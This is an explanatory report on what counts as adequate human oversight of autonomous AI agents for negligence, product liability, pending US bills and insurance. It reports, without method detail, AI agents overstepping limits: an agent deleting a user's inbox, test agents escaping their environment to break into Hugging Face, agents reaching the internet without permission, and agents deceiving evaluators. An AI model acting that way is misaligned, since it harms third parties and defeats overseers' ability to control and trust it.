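# What counts as reasonable human oversight of autonomous AI tools for liability and insurance purposes

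## What oversight of an AI agent is, and why liability and insurance depend on it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, code or payments. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, screen job applicants and pay bills, often with nobody approving each step. When an agent causes a loss, a court may have to decide whether the people who deployed it took reasonable care, and an insurer has to decide whether to pay. Both decisions can depend on human oversight, meaning what people did, and were able to do, to direct, watch and correct the agent. There is no agreed measure of how much oversight is enough.

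### What an agent does that ordinary software does not

Most business software follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand. If a payroll program pays the wrong amount, somebody entered a wrong figure or wrote a wrong rule, and an investigator can usually find the error. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, generally using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, attributes the difference to an agent's ability to take different routes to a goal as circumstances change. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the example of an agent handling someone's travel plans, which might compare prices, check the calendar and book the flights. Nobody wrote those steps beforehand, and the agent may take different ones for the next trip.

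The agent can do none of this without the access people give it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to proceed. An agent that can only read files will rarely do much damage, however freely it plans, but one that holds the company's bank credentials can do a great deal even if it follows a strict script. Some newer agents operate a computer and browser as a person would, so their action-space includes nearly anything a member of staff could click on.

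The difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition, and adds that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. The most useful definition of autonomy for liability is in *Response to Consultation* by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that certifies agents against its own standard. It defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can select and perform actions without a person's approval at the time, taking into account how far-reaching and reversible those actions are.

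Reversibility matters because agents act fast. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary's survey, describes how OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The deletion was immediate and permanent, and it was hard to reconstruct afterwards what the agent had done and why.

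Overseeing an AI agent differs from managing a junior employee. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that included advice to adapt personnel controls to agents as "synthetic employees". The board dropped that advice from its final guidance in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager who has read ten sensible letters by a new clerk can check the eleventh a little less closely, but has less reason to do so when an agent wrote them.

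### Three forms of oversight, and limits that work without an overseer

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' supplier invoices. Prior approval, often called "human in the loop", requires a person to agree before an action takes effect, so the agent prepares each payment and a bookkeeper releases it. In live monitoring, or "human on the loop", a person watches the agent act and can intervene. The agent sends the payments itself, while the bookkeeper follows them on a screen and can halt them. In later review, a person checks all or a sample of the actions after they have taken effect. For example, every Friday the bookkeeper compares one payment in fifty with its invoice.

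Prior approval can prevent a loss, but the agent can then work only as fast as the approver. Live monitoring prevents a loss only if somebody notices the problem and acts in time, so it suits work in which trouble builds up gradually. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. Later review cannot prevent the first error, but it can prevent a repeat and may leave time to reverse the damage. Any of these can become nominal oversight, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

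In practice firms combine them. IMDA describes a range of oversight. At one end, a person approves every action. In between, a person approves significant steps, or only critical ones such as payments above a set amount. At the other end, the agent runs without approval and someone may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. The Financial Stability Board similarly advises firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, The Express Tribune reported.

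Limits built into the system are separate from human approval. The bookkeeping firm could cap each payment at £5,000 and let the agent pay only suppliers already on file. Those limits apply even when nobody is on duty, whereas the value of an approval depends on how attentive the approver is at the time. IMDA advises firms to prefer limits that hold whatever the agent decides, such as blocking a tool outright instead of instructing the agent not to use it.

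A stop control is hard to classify as either a limit or monitoring. Engineers build it into the system, but it does nothing until a person or an automatic alarm triggers it. The Financial Stability Board lists the "kill switch" as a form of human oversight. It is safer to count the switch as a limit and the person who can trigger it as monitoring, because either can be missing.

These terms are less settled than their users tend to assume. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that advises insurers, observes in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people often invoke the human in the loop with "little clarity as to what this means in practice". The Financial Stability Board uses the phrase to mean that a human approves all the AI's decisions, while Macfarlanes uses it for a person who monitors high-impact actions. A deployer that requires human approval only for payments above £5,000 has a human in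 the loop under Macfarlanes' definition but not under the Board's. If an insurer asks on an application form whether there is a human in the loop, the deployer can honestly answer "yes" and later face an argument about whether it misdescribed the risk.

### The parties, and what each wants "adequate" to mean

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems. An individual user sets the agent tasks or relies on its results. Users are usually the deployer's employees, but someone who runs an agent at home is both user and deployer. The injured third party is someone outside this arrangement, such as a client whose money went to the wrong account or a job applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected. The insurer has agreed to bear part of the loss. Real supply chains involve more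 parties. IMDA separately identifies platform providers, tool suppliers and companies that assemble agents from other people's models, and one organisation may fill several of these roles.

Developers want oversight to be the deployer's job. Clifford Chance says that in the usual contract the supplier provides the software "as is", disclaims reliance on its outputs, caps its own liability at the fees paid and leaves legal compliance to the deployer. The more deployers must do for their oversight to count as adequate, the better this allocation looks. But many of these contracts give the deployer no right to see the agent's logs or to suspend it in real time, so the deployer may be answerable for supervision it cannot carry out.

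Deployers want a standard that they can know in advance and meet without giving up their reason for buying the agent. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, said in an article carried by TPI Media Group that the point of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Requiring a person to approve everything would remove most of the saving. Individual users worry about personal blame. A clerk who gives four hundred approvals a day under their own name would want any definition of oversight to account for the time and authority they had.

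An injured third party never agreed to the agent's use and benefits from a demanding standard of oversight. They benefit even more from a rule that makes someone with money compensate them, whether or not anyone was careful.

Insurers want something they can check before a loss. Stephen Turner of DAC Beachcroft says they should ask detailed questions about a customer's AI oversight. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wants records of what the agent did, what permissions it had, and who approved or overrode its actions. It also wants evidence that staff can pause the agent and that someone has tested whether the pause works. The company discloses a commercial interest in such assessments, and it accepts that certification neither guarantees safety nor moves accountability away from the deployer.

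### Negligence, strict liability and liability insurance

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the standard of care (the level of care a court requires of a party in the circumstances), and that this failure caused the harm. If even a diligent reviewer would have missed the error, the lack of a reviewer did not cause the loss. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a study of United States law, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) think courts are unlikely to find that using an agent for a given task was careless in itself, just as courts do not ask whether a driver should have taken the car out at all. If they are right, much of the argument will be about how the deployer set up and monitored the agent. Negligence law developed around physical injury and damage, and courts are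 slower to allow it for purely financial loss, such as that from a misdirected payment or a mispriced product. Claims for such losses will often rest on a contract.

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to sellers of defective products, although they judge a product's design and warnings by tests close to reasonableness. Weil and colleagues doubt that most courts would treat AI agents as abnormally dangerous unless a major event forced them to. A related doctrine, vicarious liability, makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. When Weil and colleagues wrote in November 2024, no court had extended this doctrine to an AI agent. Li considers it beyond serious dispute that agents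 are tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners, but that attribution does not determine whether anyone was careless. Where strict liability does apply, good oversight is not a defence, though it still makes claims rarer.

Under liability insurance, an insurer promises to pay what the insured becomes legally liable to pay others, and usually the cost of defending the claim, up to a limit and subject to the policy's terms. The insured's own losses need first-party cover, so a liability policy would not have paid Yue for the lost inbox. Liability insurance exists in large part to pay for carelessness, which makes it hard to make oversight a condition of cover. If the insurer could refuse every claim in which supervision fell short, the deployer would have bought very little protection. According to Weil and colleagues, liability rules create much of the demand for insurance, and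 insurers can then reward precautions with lower premiums.

### Four kinds of policy, none designed for agents

General liability insurance is meant for businesses that injure people or damage their property, for example when a customer slips on a wet floor. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, pays when a client loses money through a mistake in professional work, such as an accountant's wrong tax advice. Technology E&O does the same for companies that sell software or technical services, so it suits a developer better than a deployer. After a data breach or an attack on computer systems, cyber insurance typically pays to investigate, notify the people affected and restore data. Many cyber policies also cover lost income and claims by people whose data was exposed.

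An agent's mistakes can fall under different lines of insurance. Li imagines one agent that leaks its login credentials while calling an outside service, which is a cyber loss, and another that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, which is an E&O loss. Li assigns a third scenario, in which two agents coordinating a task exchange details about a client's business, to both. An agent could also cause physical harm. DAC Beachcroft gives the example of an AI system in a food factory that corrects a fault without alerting anyone, changing the ratio of ingredients and making the product hazardous. The kind of harm usually determines which policy applies, unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion, a term that removes AI-related losses from cover.

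### The same oversight, judged before the loss and after it

Suppose the bookkeeping firm relies on its £5,000 cap and its Friday check of one payment in fifty. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails new bank details. The agent accepts them and, within a week, sends a hundred payments of £900 to the wrong account. The clients lose £90,000. Every payment is under the cap, and a random sample of one in fifty would on average include two of them, after the money had left.

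The firm's insurer had assessed this arrangement months earlier, from a description. It could not know which action would go wrong, so it had to judge whether the cap, the sampling rate and the records were adequate for thousands of future payments. Past performance was a limited guide, since an agent may handle the same input differently on another day. Li identifies that unpredictability and the thin audit trail as the two facts that define the underwriting problem.

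A court reviews the arrangement after the loss. It knows which hundred payments failed, and the clients' lawyer can point out that one telephone call to the supplier would have stopped them all. Judges are supposed to ask what a careful firm would have done with the knowledge it had at the time, but a missing precaution is far easier to identify once they know what went wrong.

The firm has to satisfy both with one set of arrangements. Published guidance gives general direction but does not specify how much oversight is enough, so a firm cannot use it to determine whether one payment in fifty was sufficient. The Financial Stability Board offered its draft practices as a menu, expressly not as an international standard, and its final version leaves each firm to set its own risk-based triggers.

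## When liability depends on how well the agent was overseen

The first step in any assessment is to find out whether oversight matters to the claim, which depends on what the claimant has to prove. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, so a deployer that supervised its agent well can defeat it. A claim based on a firm promise or a defective product usually requires no such proof, and in those cases even careful human approval of the agent's actions is no defence.

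The same incident can lead to one claim that depends on how well the agent was overseen and another that does not. If the bookkeeping firm's engagement letter promises reasonable care in paying suppliers, the clients who lost £90,000 must show that the payment cap and the Friday sample fell short of reasonable care. If the letter instead promises that the firm will telephone a supplier before paying into a new account, the firm broke its promise no matter how closely anyone was watching the agent.

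### Statements and contracts made through an agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer. Air Canada refused him the reduction, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

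In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information given by its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

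The case is good authority for attributing an AI system's acts to the business that uses it, but weaker authority for treating oversight as irrelevant. Rivers decided the case as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. If the airline had shown that staff regularly tested the chatbot's answers against its fare rules, he would have had to consider that evidence. He rejected Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court.

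US law is clearer on contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A deployer therefore cannot get out of a bad contract merely by showing that nobody had looked at it. It may have other defences, such as a mistake that the other side knew about, but these can be narrow. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that software had made at roughly 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but when an AI agent chooses its own steps, it is much less clear whose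 knowledge a court should examine.

Google argued before a regional court in Munich that users were responsible for checking AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with search results. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. The court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). It rejected Google's argument and treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Semafor reported the court's reasoning that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer.

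Many deployers put a notice under their agent's answers warning that it can make mistakes. The Munich reasoning suggests that they should not rely on the notice, least of all against someone like the publisher, who was not the reader and had no chance to check the answer. However, Google said that the decision was not yet final and that it would appeal, Security Management reported. Even if the ruling stands, evidence of careful oversight could still help a defendant whom the publisher sued for damages. A German court can order a business to stop making an unlawful statement without finding it careless, but damages generally require fault.

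### Product liability and the new European directive

Product liability falls mainly on the developer. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

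A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can reasonably expect or the law requires. A claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer also remains liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. A deployer that only uses an agent is generally outside the directive, but one that substantially modifies the agent without the developer's involvement can become liable as its manufacturer.

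A deployer's poor oversight does little to reduce the developer's liability here. If a defect and the deployer's failure to catch the error together caused the damage, the developer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the deployer. The developer can ask for a reduction if the victim was also at fault, for instance a home user who ignored clear instructions. The product's own oversight features can affect the developer's liability, because a court considers the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. An agent that controls a heating system and cannot be stopped might be defective for that reason alone.

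The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Take a home agent that switches off the boiler in January, so that the pipes freeze and burst. The owner has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

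- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could include a duty under the EU AI Act to build in human oversight;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

Once the owner proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the owner shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it also has reason to keep good records.

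Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss. It would not have helped the bookkeeping firm's clients, even in an EU country. It could help a consumer who fell ill after an AI system changed the recipe in a food factory.

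Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, a claimant in a state that misses the deadline has to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Anyone assessing a European claim should therefore check whether the country has its new statute in force and how it treats the development-risk defence, which protects a developer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive lets states depart from that defence in some circumstances.

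American product liability is mostly state law, and it is less settled for software. In a summary of its model product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. Some courts have begun to treat them as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, without finding the chatbot defective. Contracts that pass responsibility from developers to deployers can determine which company finally pays, but they normally cannot take away the claim of an injured third party who never signed them.

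### Negligence, and the defence that the agent acted by itself

In a negligence case, the quality of the deployer's oversight can decide the outcome. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This stops a deployer from avoiding discussion of its oversight by arguing that the agent, and no person, chose the harmful action.

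The statute preserves their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets them present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so they are not strictly liable. If the bookkeeping firm were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to accept the new bank details, but it could argue that the fraudster's email would have fooled a careful clerk, or that the developer had sold it an agent known to be vulnerable to such emails.

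AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it still lets them argue that no reasonable firm could have foreseen that an agent would do what this one did. The two arguments are hard to separate, and defendants will presumably present the first as the second. Judges can distinguish them by asking what the firm knew about agents of this kind and what it did with that knowledge, so they will still need to examine the firm's oversight.

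It is also getting harder for defendants to deny that harm from AI agents was foreseeable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and further incidents followed. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. Kajunju was discussing the knowledge that hacking law requires, but the point is stronger in negligence, where it is enough that the defendant should have known.

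A claimant could avoid arguing about oversight if courts held deployers vicariously liable for their AI agents, as employers are for employees. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it is hard to see how it could breach one. Until a court or legislature resolves this, someone suing a deployer in negligence generally has to identify a human failing, such as choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much access or not watching it.

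### The proposals in Congress

Four proposals in Congress would change which claims a defendant can defeat by showing oversight. None is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed on product liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect, for which the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial loss. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability under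 the Act.

Under this bill, deployers would be liable in the same way as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Careless supervision is not one of those grounds, so the victim of a badly supervised agent would presumably sue the deployer for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place to the same extent, including under strict liability. This is a risk for deployers that buy from small or foreign developers.

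Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, written with Senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by agents. According to the fullest account, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause such damage. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described this as liability for reckless deployment. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, and usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A deployer that oversaw its agent poorly could therefore be negligent without being liable under this bill, while a developer would have to meet something close to the ordinary negligence standard.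 The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it had been introduced, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go furthest. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan released the draft legislation in October and that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

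Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that shop, bank or manage accounts for consumers, began as a discussion draft in June 2026. Warner introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The June draft would require these agents to act with the care, skill and diligence of an "ordinarily prudent person" and to keep real-time records of what they do, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office. No contract could waive these duties, and the provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents complied.

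A court normally asks whether the people in charge of a machine were careful, but under Warner's bill the first question would be whether the agent itself behaved as a careful person would. A provider with diligent staff could still have an agent that failed this test, though the provider itself would only have to take reasonable measures. The bill also doesn't specify who bears many of the losses. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not determine whether the booking binds the consumer, or how to divide the loss if the agent acted without authority.

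### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws work better than new rules. This approach is attractive because courts can act on harm that has happened, without a legislature first having to predict what agents will do.

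Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September that he wants to see whether product liability and consumer protection law prove inadequate before Congress adds to them, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. He also warned against listening only to the established AI companies about how the government should regulate them. Businesses that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, he said, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Ferguson argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

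Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is a lot to infer from one remark, since a chairman's speech is not a rule, but the remark is a fair indication of what the FTC's investigators will ask for. They have reportedly begun an inquiry with OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that covers their controls on agents.

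Ferguson's comparison with a tool fits an agent that does what somebody told it to do, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally gained access without authorisation and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute for a charge over such hacks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment complete with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

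Ohm told the same hearing that existing state tort law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could also be a basis for accountability, Roll Call reported. But he also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack, LaCasse reports. He recommended holding both strictly liable for serious injury or death tied to such an incident.

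Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a wider gap. He told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is a fair description of cases where nobody intended the harm or was careless. If somebody was careless, the victim may already have a negligence claim but has to prove it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), arguing for a strict liability bill, calls this an impossible burden when the evidence is inside a few developers' laboratories. The European directive deals with the same problem through disclosure and presumptions.

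The argument about gaps rests on a choice about who should bear the losses that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Negligence law leaves them with the victim. Trahan's draft would move them to the developer, and Ohm would in some cases move them to the deployer as well. For now, most of the law on a deployer's supervision of its agent is negligence law, so the quality of that supervision can decide the case.

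| Type of claim | Usual defendant | What oversight changes |
|---|---|---|
| False statement by an agent | The business that presents the statement as its own | It may defeat a claim for damages that requires fault, but not necessarily an order to stop |
| Contract made by an agent | The deployer or user | Lack of review does not by itself undo the contract; prior approval can prevent a bad one |
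| Broken promise of a definite result | The deployer | It is no defence |
| Negligence, or a broken promise to take reasonable care | The deployer, and sometimes the developer or user | It can defeat the claim |
| Product liability under the EU directive | The developer, or a deployer that substantially modified the product | Watching the agent is no defence; missing oversight features may make the product defective |
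| US federal hacking law | The developer or deployer | Records can show what people knew and intended |

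## How a court applies the test of reasonable care to oversight

A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach and causation, and whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm can matter to each. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that in American courts a judge decides whether there was a duty and a jury usually decides breach and causation. The people who assess a deployer's oversight may therefore have no technical background. In England a judge normally decides all three.

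### Duty

Using an AI agent does not change whether someone owes a duty of care. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) derives the deployer's duty from its relationship with the injured person. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic agent owes the patient the same duty as any other doctor, and the bookkeeping firm owes its clients care because it agreed to handle their money. The duty is narrower for purely financial loss and widest for physical harm and property damage, where a company owes it to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities" (Lawfare, 2024).

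Evidence about oversight matters here mainly because it shows who took on the job. A vendor that sells live monitoring as a service has probably accepted a duty that a vendor that sells only the software has not. The engagement letter, the service contract and the sales material can show who accepted the duty.

In most American states, the judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty, though a few, such as Arizona and Wisconsin, leave it to the jury at later steps. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury sees any logs. Abungu wants judges to treat injuries caused by autonomous agents through malfunction, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal as a foreseeable category of harm, so that more of these cases reach a jury. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help the clients who lost £90,000.

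### Foreseeability after the 2026 escapes

A defendant need not have foreseen the exact accident. Abungu uses the standard example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Herbosch applies this to agents, where a foreseeable category of harm is enough even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. Lawyers therefore argue about how broadly to describe what happened. The clients will say that the agent paid a fraudster, while the firm will say that it accepted one unusually clever email for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

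Developers can no longer plausibly say that nobody expected an agent to break out of its limits. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. In early August, Meta became the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had gone rogue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). At about the same time, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

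OpenAI may struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable, although Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the company called the incident "unprecedented". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a breakdown in internal reporting is a poor defence, and a claimant could argue that the breakdown was itself careless.

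Whether an escape was foreseeable also depends on who the defendant is. A developer that tests powerful models with reduced safeguards has had clear public warning since 21 July at the latest. For businesses that let agents write and run code on a connected network, 26 August may be the more important date, because OpenAI warned that day that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable. A court would expect a small bookkeeping firm to read its supplier's warnings and to know about long-established risks such as invoice fraud, but not to study a laboratory's incident report.

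The escapes make it harder for a firm to argue that its agent's disobedience was a surprise if the firm told the agent in writing to stay out of a system when it could have withdrawn the agent's access.

A deployer's own records may contain the most damaging warnings. If staff had already overridden the agent six times for accepting changed bank details, the firm knew about the problem before it happened a seventh time, and failing to look at the records would be no excuse. Judges tell juries to avoid hindsight, but Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. The firm's best protection against that is probably a dated note of which risks it considered and why it chose its controls.

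### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test of breach comes from a case about an absent human overseer. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted her mooring lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, as the man in charge had been ashore for 21 hours.

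In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of an unattended barge was partly to blame for an accident. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss if it happened, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He did not decide whether someone also had to be aboard at night.

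Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a court has to weigh the cost of each one against the additional loss it would avoid. If a precaution with cost B lowers the probability of a loss L from P₀ to P₁, reasonable care requires it when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L. When the precaution is a second reviewer, the court should count only the losses avoided by catching errors that the first reviewer missed.

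Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* suggests that insurers in effect apply the formula through their prices, because a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than its premium. But the firm should compare the cost of the measure with the reduction in its premium, not with the whole premium. A £10,000 measure that cuts a £50,000 premium by £1,000 is a bad purchase on those figures.

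The claimant chooses which missing precaution to argue about, and usually chooses a cheap one. If the bookkeeping firm's clients argue only that somebody should have telephoned the supplier when its bank details changed, the firm cannot answer by proving that approving every payment would cost more than the agent saves. Such a call takes a few minutes, and few suppliers change banks in any month. The firm would need evidence against requiring the call, such as proof that another control already dealt with the same fraud.

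Juries seldom use a formula to decide whether someone took reasonable care. A judge typically tells them to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and they weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions. For agents, Herbosch also considers whether the deployer chose one suited to the task, how much of its output anyone examined, and whether the reviewer could understand its reasons well enough to disagree with them. An agent that explains itself clearly is easier to supervise, so choosing one is some evidence of care.

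More oversight can also make people less careful. Herbosch describes alert fatigue, in which people who constantly dismiss warnings stop noticing the important ones, and suggests a slightly more lenient standard for deployers that oversee routine, repetitive work. That leniency seems fair to a clerk who handles four hundred approvals a day, but it is harder to justify for the firm that chose to give one clerk that workload.

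### Custom, rules and the firm's own policy

Defendants can be liable even if they did what everyone else does, though they often raise this as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather forecasts, and most tug owners did not supply one. Hand, who also decided this case, held the owners liable, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

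An industry's usual practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the duty can require more. If most firms with payment agents check a weekly sample, the bookkeeping firm can point to that, but the clients can reply that the whole trade is careless. A firm that does less than its competitors is in a much weaker position. Abungu uses the same rule against developers who defend opaque models by saying that everyone builds them that way.

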